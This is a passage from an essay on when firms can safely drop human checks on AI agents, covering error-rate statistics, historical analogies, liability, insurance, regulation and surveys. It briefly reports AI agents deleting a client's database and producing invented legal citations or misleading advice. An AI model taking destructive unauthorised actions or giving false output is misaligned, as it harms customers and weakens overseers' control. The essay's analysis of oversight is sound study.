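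A firm worried about such failures needs other evidence or safeguards. It can make the action impossible with a permission limit, make it reversible, or set up test cases in which the agent could cause the disaster on a copy of the system. It can also study near misses, which are more common than disasters. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of driverless cars did this in 2016. When a safety driver took over, engineers worked out afterwards whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

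### When a clean record stops counting

The rule of three assumes that the next action will resemble the ones in the record. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation depends on the same assumption about the car and how people use it. He accepts that the assumption is normally wrong, but thinks the calculation is useful because it shows how little a record would prove even under ideal conditions.

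A new version of the model breaks the assumption most obviously, and strictly it resets n to zero. In practice, the old record is still some evidence if the new version does well on the same test cases, though Strigini says strong claims remain hard to prove even with methods that allow for changes. Nolla's first two stages together last at least twelve weeks, so an AI company could release a new model before the 500th patient.

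A change in the task has the same effect, and it can be less obvious. In another Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and good results with blood pressure pills are weak evidence about antidepressants. The original agreement let the system advance to lighter oversight after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state has since changed the requirement to 250 within each group of medications. If the first 250 had been spread evenly over five groups, a record without errors would have been evidence that the overall error rate was below 1.2%, but only that the rate within each group was below 6%.

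Nolla's adviser would like to extend its service to patients from the age of 13, and also sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. A clean record of treating acne in adults would justify very little of this expansion. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to offer only the services in its approved proposal and requires all parties to sign any change. Most firms have no such rule for their own agents, so an agent whose checks were removed because it answered delivery questions well may be changing customers' orders a month later, still unchecked.

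If an agent fails on one request in 10,000, ordinary customers will rarely make that request, but an attacker can search for it and then repeat it all day. Doctronic's pilot had reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office's conclusion, that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, is consistent with both findings.

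Actions can also fail together. If 500 invoices come from 25 suppliers, and the agent either handles a supplier's format correctly or gets all of that supplier's invoices wrong, the firm has closer to 25 independent trials than 500. The limit is then about 11% rather than 0.6%.

Finally, reviewers miss things. If they catch a share d of the errors, a clean record limits the error rate only to

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

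With a detection rate of 70%, 100 clean reviews put an upper limit of 4.3% on p. Two reviewers who each catch 70%, and who miss different errors, would together catch 91% and lower the limit to 3.3%. This is one reason to have two physicians at the start. If tired reviewers catch only 10%, the limit is 30%, and the clean record does not justify giving the agent bigger jobs.

### The lift attendant

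Owners of other machines have kept human attendants until they felt able to do without them, and a clean record was never the only reason for removing the attendants. When passenger lifts appeared in the 1850s, attendants drove them by hand, lined up the car with each floor and opened the doors. Push-button lifts were available for small buildings by the 1890s, but large offices and department stores kept attendants until the 1950s and 1960s, about half a century after a machine could do the basic work.

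Equipment made it possible to remove lift operators. Brakes that grip the rails if the cable fails date from the 1850s. Lifts later gained interlocks that prevent the car from moving while a door is open, automatic levelling, and controls that could direct a whole bank of lifts at rush hour. Labour disputes probably sped up the change, and a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators and other building workers gave owners a strong reason to want lifts that ran without operators. Mechanics, inspectors and someone to answer the emergency telephone remained.

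An interlock is a permission limit that works however badly the controls malfunction, which makes it the most useful part of the comparison. But a lift can do only a handful of things, so engineers could list the dangerous ones and block each one. Nobody can write such a list for an agent that sends emails and edits programs. A lift that detects a fault can usually stop and wait safely, whereas an agent that stops halfway through a payment run may leave some suppliers paid twice and others not at all.

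### The third seat in the cockpit

Large airliners of the 1940s carried a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems while two pilots flew. American rules required an engineer on heavy airliners until the mid-1960s, when regulators began to judge each design by the crew's workload instead of the aircraft's weight. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 then flew with two pilots. Pilots' unions objected to two-pilot crews on larger aircraft, and in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation safely. The Boeing 767 entered service with two pilots the following year. New designs had included a flight engineer for about 40 years, and older aircraft still in service kept theirs for longer.

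By then regulators had more than fifteen years of experience with two-pilot jets. Jet engines also needed less attention than piston engines, and computers now monitored the aircraft's systems and displayed faults in order of urgency. Two pilots remained, each checking the other, with dispatchers and mechanics on the ground. Crews have not shrunk further so far. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that it could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as two.

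Experience with smaller jets was useful but could not have established the safety of a new airliner. Strigini and a colleague argued in 1993 that test flying adds almost no support to a claim that an aircraft will have less than one accident per billion hours. Regulators also rely on part-by-part analysis of the design, and no comparable analysis of an AI model exists yet. Airliners change slowly, and a manufacturer needs approval for significant modifications, so evidence about a type stays relevant for decades. The engineer mostly operated equipment rather than reviewing the pilots' decisions, so removing the engineer was closer to automating a job than to removing a check.

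### The safety driver

Robotaxis are the closest of these cases to AI agents, because a safety driver's whole job is to watch a machine and step in when needed. Google began its driverless car project in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, first took the safety driver out of some cars in Arizona in 2017 and opened a fully driverless service to the public there in 2020.

By then Waymo had driven roughly 20 million miles on public roads, about 7% of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. It also relied on other evidence, including billions of simulated miles and studies of what its cars would have done if safety drivers had not taken over. It limited the service at first to suburbs with wide roads and good weather. Waymo kept measuring safety after it removed the drivers, and much of the direct evidence about serious crashes came only then, as the cars passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025.

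Safety drivers were an imperfect check. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Removing them too early was also harmful. In 2023 a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that public backlash from a crash could stop the whole industry, but this crash ended only Cruise's service.

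As of late 2026, remote staff still help robotaxis when their software can't handle a situation, for example by advising a car how to get around a blocked lane, and ground crews collect cars that are stuck. A remote adviser can't prevent a collision that happens in two seconds, so the car has to handle emergencies alone and request help only when it can safely wait. An AI agent could work the same way, provided it recognizes when it needs help.

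The comparison fails mainly because the online shop's errors are harder to see afterwards than Waymo's crashes. A crash is hard to miss, police and insurers record serious ones, and national statistics show how often human drivers have them. Waymo could therefore keep counting failures with nobody in the driver's seat. When the shop's agent refunds $640 instead of $320, there is no visible sign of the error, and no national statistics show how often human clerks make the same mistake. If the shop removes its reviewers, it has to pay to have a random sample checked to get the kind of evidence that Waymo gets from its crash reports.

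## Who pays when an unchecked agent fails

A firm that knows its agent's error rate exactly may still drop a check too early, because other people bear some of the loss. If the online shop's agent refunds $640 instead of $320, the shop loses $320. If the agent refunds $160, the customer loses $160, and the shop makes up the difference only if the customer notices and complains.

### The firm's share of the loss

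If b is the share of the loss that the firm itself bears, the firm will keep a check when

b × p × d × L > c + cost of delay + cost of wrongful rejection

The check from the earlier example prevents $7.00 of losses per action and costs $3.70. If b, the firm's share of the losses, is 40%, the check saves the firm only $2.80, so the firm drops it. Dropping it gains the firm 90 cents per action and costs other people $4.20. Over 10,000 actions, the firm gains $9,000 and others lose $42,000. The firm would keep the check only if b were above about 53%.

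b includes losses from customers leaving as well as court judgments, so it can exceed 100%. A firm whose mistake makes the news may lose more than its victim did. When a better model lowered the check's benefit to $1.75, the right decision was to drop the check, but a firm with a b of 250% would count the benefit as $4.38 and keep the check.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* includes the same share in its model and calls it the deployer's "skin in the game". Catalini, Hui and Wu add that firms also check too little because their checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms use for free. They find that a firm spends more on checks as its liability or the number of agents it runs increases, and less as agents become better aligned. A firm that bears none of the loss spends as little as it can, however many agents it runs.

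### Strict liability, negligence and firms that can't pay

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Either rule can lead a wealthy firm to buy the right checks. Strict liability raises b to 100%, and negligence can make being found careless cost more than the check.

The rules have different effects on a firm that couldn't pay the damages. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a firm with $30,000 of assets treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, which makes b 30%. Suppose such a firm's agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss, and checks costing $2,500 a year would lower the chance to 4%. The checks would prevent $6,000 of expected losses a year, so the firm ought to buy them. The rows below show what it expects to pay each year, assuming a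 court would consider these checks reasonable care.

| Firm's assets | Strict liability, with checks | Strict liability, without | Negligence, with checks | Negligence, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | $6,500 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| $30,000 | $3,700 | $3,000 | $2,500 | $3,000 |
| $20,000 | $3,300 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $2,000 |

The $30,000 firm buys the checks under negligence, where they remove its liability, but skips them under strict liability, where they only make a judgment less likely. The $20,000 firm skips them under both rules.

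This is an advantage of negligence for small firms, but it depends on courts knowing which checks are reasonable, and few standards for overseeing agents are old enough to have been tested in court. Negligence also leaves victims with the $4,000 a year of expected losses that the checks don't prevent. If the agent is worth $5,000 a year to the firm, the firm will use it, because the checks cost only $2,500. But the checks and remaining losses total $6,500, so it would be better if nobody used the agent for this job. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne also questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk agents pose to others.

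### Contracts between the developer, the firm and the customer

Contracts can shift a loss from one party to another before a dispute reaches court. In *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, Goryachev (2026) cites an insurance-industry report that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the shop pays $500 a month for its agent and a fault in the model causes a $100,000 loss, the shop can recover at most $6,000 from the developer under that cap.

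Such a cap raises the shop's b, which is partly good because the shop chooses the agent's permissions and checks. But only the developer can fix the model, and the cap leaves the developer with 6% of the loss. The shop's own terms of sale may limit what its customers can recover, which lowers b again. Shavell suggests extending liability to a wealthier party that can control the one causing harm. A developer that shared liability for small customers' agents would have a reason to insist on backups and spending limits.

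European law is about to restrict these contracts for some kinds of harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies no-fault product liability to software and treats an AI developer as its manufacturer. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and it can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, companies can't exclude this liability by contract, and the new rules cover products placed on the market after December 8, 2026.

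However, the directive covers few of the mistakes office agents make. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for purely financial losses, so a customer whose refund is too small has no claim under it. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so the car rental companies that lost access to their reservations when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would probably have had no claim either. Data that a victim can restore from a backup free of charge is not automatically a loss under the directive, so a recovery mechanism can reduce the developer's liability as well as the harm.

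### What courts and legislatures have decided

Firms have tried to avoid liability by blaming the AI. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot's misleading advice about a fare. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the seller took reasonable care.

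California has since ruled out this defence. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It doesn't create strict liability, so a firm that took reasonable care may still pay nothing.

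In *AI and Liability*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, as it would a human employee. Otherwise firms would have a reason to replace people with worse software. Suppose an employee does a task for $4 and causes $5 of expected losses, while an AI agent does it for $1 and causes $10. The employee is cheaper overall, at $9 against $11. But if the firm had to pay for the employee's mistakes and not the agent's, the agent would cost it only $1, against $9 for the employee.

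A German ruling goes further than the Air Canada case. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The court treated the summary as Google's own content and rejected the argument that people can check the sources themselves. Google repeated that argument after the ruling, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Air Canada had also pointed out that its chatbot linked to the correct policy. If other courts agree, a firm can't rely on its customers to check its AI's output. The Munich ruling is only an interim injunction, though, and it concerns statements rather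 than actions.

A case about an actual agent suggests that responsibility may fall on the user. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose shopping agent entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the main American computer-crime statute. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports. The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the decision is narrow, because the court ruled at an early stage of the case and only on whether these facts amounted to access by Perplexity.

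None of these decisions settles who pays when a firm's agent wires money to the wrong supplier or deletes a client's files, but they make it harder for everyone involved to say that nobody is responsible. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat agents as independent actors. This probably raises a deploying firm's b for errors that injure or mislead someone who can sue, but changes it little for small losses that nobody notices.

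### Why insurers find agents hard to price

Insurance can restore a small firm's incentive to check, but only if the insurer can see the checks. Suppose the $30,000 firm has to buy full cover for the $100,000 loss. An insurer that charges the expected loss would set the premium at $10,000 a year without checks and $4,000 with them, so the firm would spend $2,500 on checks to save $6,000. But if the insurer can't tell whether the firm checks, the premium is the same either way, and the firm saves money by not checking. Shavell proves that compulsory insurance can therefore lead a firm to take less care than it would if it were uninsured and feared losing its assets.

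Nor would the firm buy this cover voluntarily. Seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

Shavell adds that insurers can verify equipment more easily than behaviour. In agent oversight, an insurer can quickly inspect a permission limit or test a backup, but it can't easily tell whether reviewers read what they approve. Insurance may therefore push firms towards software and recovery tools. A firm that wanted a discount for human sign-off could show the insurer how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

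Insurers say AI is difficult to cover. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body, names three main obstacles to insuring generative AI: the largest possible losses are too big, average losses are high, and customers know more about their risks than insurers do. In its report, as quoted by Insurance News, the association also attributes higher underwriting costs to a "lack of historical loss data and legal uncertainty".

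Insurers have little data on losses caused by AI agents. If losses are independent, an insurer that has recorded 10 of them can estimate their frequency only to within about 60% either way. With 100 losses, it can estimate the frequency to within about 20%, but by then many of its customers will be using different models from those involved in the earlier losses.

Insured losses may not be independent, since many firms use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. It expects to pay $1 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will pay more than $2 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every firm uses the same model and they all fail together, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $100 million. The average is still $1 million a year, but a $100 million payout would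 bankrupt a small insurer.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Insurance Services Office writes standard wording that many American insurers use, and its forms dated January 2026 let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One of these forms, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The forms are optional, but their publisher expected insurers to adopt them quickly, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. General liability policies cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so the exclusions matter to a firm whose agent defames someone or damages equipment but hardly affect a firm whose agent overpays refunds.

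Other kinds of insurance policy are more relevant to agents. The insurer Chubb tells risk managers that one AI incident may involve several policies, including cyber, crime and professional liability. It also warns that a firm may be held responsible for an AI's output as if it came from a trusted representative, even if the vendor contributed to the failure. During 2025, professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it entirely, according to research by the broker Willis cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The same article cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI.

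There is little evidence that oversight lowers a firm's insurance premium. The Edinburgh Futures Institute recommends lower premiums for firms with transparent validation and effective monitoring, but this doesn't describe what insurers charge now. AgentInsured, a marketing site, says that insurers distinguish agents that only recommend, agents whose actions people review afterwards, and agents that act without meaningful oversight. That would be the right distinction, but a seller's description doesn't show how much any firm saves.

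Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American policy institute CSIS, says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security, so insurers priced the risk without reducing it. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one where aviation staff report safety problems. This would supply the missing figures on the frequency and size of losses.

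### Laws that require a person

Some laws require human involvement even when the AI is rarely wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design each system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For most systems, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

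Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an EU amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed it (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*). According to the European Parliament (2026), the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, so the online shop will be free to drop sign-off even after those dates.

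American rules are narrower but sometimes stricter. Since 2025, California has let health insurers refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a physician or another qualified health professional makes the decision. An AI tool can't make that decision alone, however accurate it is. In federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing, certifying that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law.

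In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a signed brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The rule that lawyers must sign their briefs made it clear whom to penalize, but it hadn't made anyone look up the cases. Courts have since penalized many other lawyers for the same mistake.

A firm that has to pay for human sign-off will look for a cheap way to get it. At $30 an hour, a 15-second glance costs about 13 cents. If the glance catches 5% of errors, it prevents 50 cents of losses per action. The figures below compare the glance with the $3.70 check.

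| | Benefit minus cost, all losses counted | Benefit minus cost to a firm with b = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Careful check | $3.30 | −$0.90 |
| Glance | $0.37 | $0.07 |

A firm that bears the whole loss would choose the careful check without any legal duty, but one that bears 40% of it would choose the glance even if the law required sign-off. Approval fatigue may reduce checks to glances even at a well-meaning firm. So a duty to involve a person works best alongside liability, or with an inspector who measures how many errors the person catches.

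The case for such duties is strongest where liability works badly. Job applicants wrongly rejected by an AI rarely learn of the mistake, let alone prove it, so the employer's b is close to zero, and no plausible damages award would raise it much. A duty also applies to the $20,000 firm that ignores both liability rules. Shavell recommends safety regulation for this reason, although he notes that it depends on the regulator knowing what to require and doesn't stop firms from taking on too many risky activities.

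People affected by a decision may also want someone to hear their case. If an insurer refuses to cover a patient with an unusual medical history, the patient can ask a physician to reconsider it, and a good physician has the authority to change the decision. This is the value V of an approver who makes a real decision.

Article 14's emphasis on being able to understand and stop a system seems better than a rule requiring a signature on every output. But an employer could comply by running a training course and providing a stop button that nobody uses. A requirement to review a random sample of outputs and report the detection rate would be harder to meet without real oversight. Utah's prescribing pilots are closer to this because they relax review only as evidence accumulates.

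### Making firms pay, and sharing the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues would rather make firms pay for their agents' mistakes than prescribe how firms use agents. Under their proposal, a firm whose agents exceed a set level of autonomy would have to carry liability insurance or hold capital in proportion to how much it uses them and the harm they could do. Regulators would first have to require standard incident reports and records of what agents did, because insurers can't set a premium without them. Firms would get some legal protection (a safe harbour) for systems that are easier to check, for example because they have independent audits and reliable rollback. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the widest effects of very advanced AI.

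The paper also argues that governments should pay for verification tools as a public good. Suppose a library of known agent failures costs $50,000 to build and would save each of 100 firms $2,000. It would save $200,000 in total, but no single firm would spend $50,000 to save $2,000. Firms that collected such records themselves would keep them secret as a competitive advantage, and others would repeat the same errors. The paper therefore proposes public test suites, registries of outcomes, shared audit formats and grants for independent testers, along with simulators to train future reviewers.

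The main objection to compulsory insurance and capital requirements is that they favour large firms. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out parties with few assets who ought to take part. Requiring the $30,000 firm to hold $100,000 would shut it out, even if it could easily afford $6,500 a year for checks and insurance. Compulsory insurance is easier on small firms because they pay premiums based on the expected loss instead of holding enough capital to cover the largest one, but it works only if an insurer will sell them a policy. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect the best reviewers to gather at a few large firms with enough capital to guarantee agents' work, leaving everyone else with less reliable automation.

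Strict rules could also stop useful work. If an agent creates $10 of value per task, with $6 going to customers and $4 to the firm, and its remaining errors cost $5, society gains $5 from each task. But a firm that has to pay for every error loses $1 per task and won't use the agent unless it can raise its price. CSIS suggests that a lack of insurance could hold back adoption of AI more than it held back earlier technology. Cautious firms would be hurt most, because reckless ones can operate without cover where the law allows it.

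These objections apply much less to incident reporting and public test suites. CSIS calls its incident database the cheapest of its proposals and the one the others depend on. A small shop could file a report in minutes, and insurers would need thousands of such reports before they could offer the shop a fair price for insuring its refund agent.

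## When firms will cut oversight, and what they have done so far

A firm has reason to cut a check when the loss the check prevents for the firm, b × p × d × L, is less than the check's full cost, including wages, delay and wrongful rejections. Better agents lower the error rate p, tired reviewers lower the detection rate d, good backups lower the loss L, and weak liability lowers the firm's share b. Any of these changes can make a check not worth keeping, so a firm that drops one hasn't necessarily found its agents reliable.

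### Why the pressure comes late

While a firm is still connecting agents to its systems, the agents produce little and a reviewer can easily keep up. The pressure to cut oversight comes once the systems work and waiting for approvals is the main limit on output. This is roughly when a firm reaches the harvest phase of the J-curve and expects to start seeing returns on its investment.

Suppose each action is worth $15 to the firm before errors. As in the earlier example, 2% of actions are wrong, an uncaught error costs $500, and a $3.70 check catches 70% of errors. On average, a checked action earns $15 − $3.00 − $3.70 = $8.30 and an unchecked one earns $15 − $10.00 = $5.00, so the check adds $3.30 per action. But one reviewer can check only 15 actions an hour, and the agents could complete 30.

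| What the firm does | Profit per hour |
|---|---|
| Checks everything, and limits agents to 15 actions | $124.50 |
| Checks nothing, and lets agents complete 30 | $150.00 |
| Checks 15 actions and lets 15 through | $199.50 |
| Hires a second reviewer and checks all 30 | $249.00 |

A manager who compares only the first two rows will drop a check that saves nearly twice what it costs. Hiring more reviewers is the best answer, but it may take months, and good ones may be scarce. Until then, the firm's best option is to check half the work, choosing the riskier half if it can identify it. Firms short of reviewers should therefore start by sorting work by risk rather than abolishing review.

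### What should go first

The order in which firms will cut oversight is an inference from the rule, and nobody has measured it directly. Suppose human sign-off costs $3.70 per action and catches 70% of errors, while a software check costs 5 cents and catches 40%. The rows below show the losses per action that each check would prevent on its own, before and after a better model lowers the error rate from 2% to 0.2%.

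| Action | Loss per error | Sign-off, at 2% | Software, at 2% | Sign-off, at 0.2% | Software, at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a web page | $20 | $0.28 | $0.16 | $0.03 | $0.02 |
| Changing a price | $200 | $2.80 | $1.60 | $0.28 | $0.16 |
| Paying a supplier | $2,000 | $28.00 | $16.00 | $2.80 | $1.60 |
| Erasing customer records for good | $50,000 | $700 | $400 | $70 | $40 |

At 2%, the firm should require sign-off only for payments and permanent deletions. At 0.2%, it should require sign-off only for deletions, and it can also drop the software check on web pages. For every kind of work, the firm should drop sign-off before software checks, because sign-off costs 74 times as much and catches less than twice as many errors. It should drop checks on reversible work before those on irreversible work, because errors in reversible work cost less.

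Fast feedback also makes a check easier to give up. If a broken web page brings complaints within minutes, the firm can keep counting errors without a reviewer, and within weeks it can collect the clean record that the rule of three requires. The shop won't know for two years whether its agent chose a bad grinder supplier, so it has reason to keep checking that choice the longest.

The last part of this order is the least certain. Although a careful firm would cut oversight of slow-feedback work last, a careless one might cut it first, because a firm that can't see a loss may act as if there were none. The manager who cut the check may also have left before the grinders start to break. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to let agents work unchecked on this kind of task.

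### Firm C stops the upkeep

Firm C builds the same scaffolding as firm A in the J-curve example and then stops maintaining it.

Suppose the scaffolding, which took 30 staff-years to build, loses 30% of its value a year. Firm A keeps nine people on upkeep to offset that loss, and the other 91 make 1.2 units each, for a total of 109.2. Firm C puts all 100 people into production and makes 120 units. It gains another five by switching off its slowest tests, whose delays and false alarms had held up good work. Both firms made 85 units the year before, so firm A reports growth of 28% and firm C reports 47%.

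Assume that firm C's errors would cost 60 units a year without any scaffolding, that the scaffolding prevents errors in proportion to its remaining value, and that the firm discovers each loss a year after the error.

| Year | Firm A, reported output | Firm C, reported output | Value left in C's scaffolding | Cost of the errors C makes that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 109.2 | 125 | 100% | 0 |
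| 4 | 109.2 | 125 | 70% | 18 |
| 5 | 109.2 | 107 | 49% | 30.6 |
| 6 | 109.2 | 94.4 | 34% | 39.4 |
| 7 | 109.2 | 85.6 | 24% | 45.6 |

In year 4, firm C is making errors that will lead to losses of 18 units, but its accounts don't show them. Its annual output falls below firm A's in year 5, but firm A's total output since year 3 doesn't overtake firm C's until year 7. A manager who ran firm C for years 3 and 4 and then left could claim 31.6 more units than firm A's manager. If firm C bore only 40% of its losses, it wouldn't have a worse year than firm A until year 8.

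Firm C is cutting the upkeep of oversight it still needs, which raises profits now and leads to losses later. Deming knew of a company that did much the same when it got rid of most of its inspectors.

Firm C loses much of its early lead if we deduct the value of the scaffolding it wears out. In year 3 it uses up nine staff-years of scaffolding. At 1.2 units each, that is 10.8 units, which cuts its lead over firm A from 15.8 units to 5. Ordinary accounts rarely include this deduction, because most firms never recorded the scaffolding as an asset.

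Sales and output per employee would make firm C look like the better firm in years 3 and 4. The number of people on upkeep is more informative, at nine in firm A and none in firm C. Regularly measuring the detection rate d with planted errors would be better still. If the scaffolding caught 80% of errors when it was new, firm A would still score 80% in year 5 and firm C would score about 39%. The planted errors must be the kinds the current agent makes, because a neglected test suite may still catch all of last year's errors. Dating each loss by when the agent made the error, rather than when someone found it, would also show that firm C's trouble began in year 4.

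### When a competitor cuts first

Even a firm that understands this may cut its oversight if a competitor does. The table shows two firms that sell the same service. Each pair of numbers gives the first firm's yearly profit and then the second's, in millions of dollars, after subtracting expected losses from errors.

| | Second firm keeps oversight | Second firm cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps oversight | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
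| First firm cuts it | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If only one of two competing firms cuts oversight, it can charge less and deliver sooner, so it takes customers from the other. If the second firm keeps its oversight, the first earns 13 by cutting and 10 by keeping. If the second firm cuts, the first earns 8 by cutting and 6 by keeping. Cutting earns more in both cases, so both firms cut and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their oversight.

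The result depends on customers being unable to tell which firm has cut oversight. Suppose they can tell, and enough of them leave a firm that cuts to move $4 million of profit to a competitor that doesn't. A firm that cuts alone then earns $9 million and its competitor earns $10 million, and keeping oversight is the better choice whatever the other firm does. The same is true for any shift above $3 million. Between $2 million and $3 million, each firm does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the market would probably split into one supplier that cuts oversight and one that keeps it. Below $2 million, both firms still cut.

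Firms that can see each other's oversight may also restrain each other. Suppose each firm would respond to a competitor's cut by permanently cutting its own oversight. The first to cut would gain $3 million for a year, then lose $2 million in every later year. A firm that values next year's profit at more than 60% of this year's would do better not to cut. If the competitor takes two years to notice, the threshold rises to about 77%, so secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

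The profit figures are invented, and real firms face different incentives. A bank whose customers would leave after one serious error may gain nothing by cutting oversight before its competitors do.

### What firms told VentureBeat

Some evidence on whether firms are cutting oversight comes from the technology news site VentureBeat, which asks companies whether agents may change live systems when only automated tests have approved the change. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the results for firms that deploy autonomous agents. The share that either allowed some such changes or were building towards allowing them within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

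This appears at first to contradict the idea that firms are moving toward dropping sign-off. Firms may have become more cautious because their tests missed errors. In August, 61% of firms that test agents before release said at least one agent or AI feature had passed and then failed customers within the past year. A firm that learns its tests miss errors should expect more errors to get through, so it has more reason to pay a reviewer. But Plumb notes that the data don't show why firms became more cautious.

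The August answers also fit the predicted order fairly well. The 56% consists of 32% that already allow unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that are still building towards allowing them. Few firms seem to expect savings soon. Only 11% of all respondents expected no growth in their reliability budget, and 30% expected human review to grow more than any other part of that budget.

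The samples are too weak to support much more than this. The two surveys reached separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. August's group of 140 included more people with the final say over buying AI, but the fall among those people was even larger, from 88% to 61%. About 118 of the 140 came from firms that deploy agents, so the August figure would have a margin of error of about nine points even if the sample had been random.

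The July figure may also have been unusually high. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports a June survey of 157 firms in which two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards allowing them. If the June question covered a similar group of firms, the share fell by about 11 points from June to August, which could be due to chance.

VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that, in the July survey, firms already hurt by a failed evaluation were the most likely to remove people from the decision. The theory implies that they should have been the least likely. Heavy use of agents may explain the result, since it could lead to both more failures and longer review queues. The firms may also be making a mistake. Renascence, summarizing the same survey of 108 firms, reports that 13% trusted automated evaluation, up from 5% in June, even though 49% had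 seen a tested agent or feature cause a problem that customers noticed.

An earlier survey fits the predicted order better. Lichtenberg (2025) reports that 6% of 603 business and technology leaders fully trusted agents to run core processes alone, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. An automation company and Amazon's cloud business sponsored the survey, and neither had an obvious reason to make trust look low. However, the answers date from July 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

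### Firms that stopped requiring a reviewer

Firms' actions are better evidence than their plans, and the best-documented cuts to oversight are in software. A programmer or agent submits a finished change as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version of the program. Traditionally, a colleague has to approve it. If the change causes trouble after merging, someone can revert it, which restores the earlier code.

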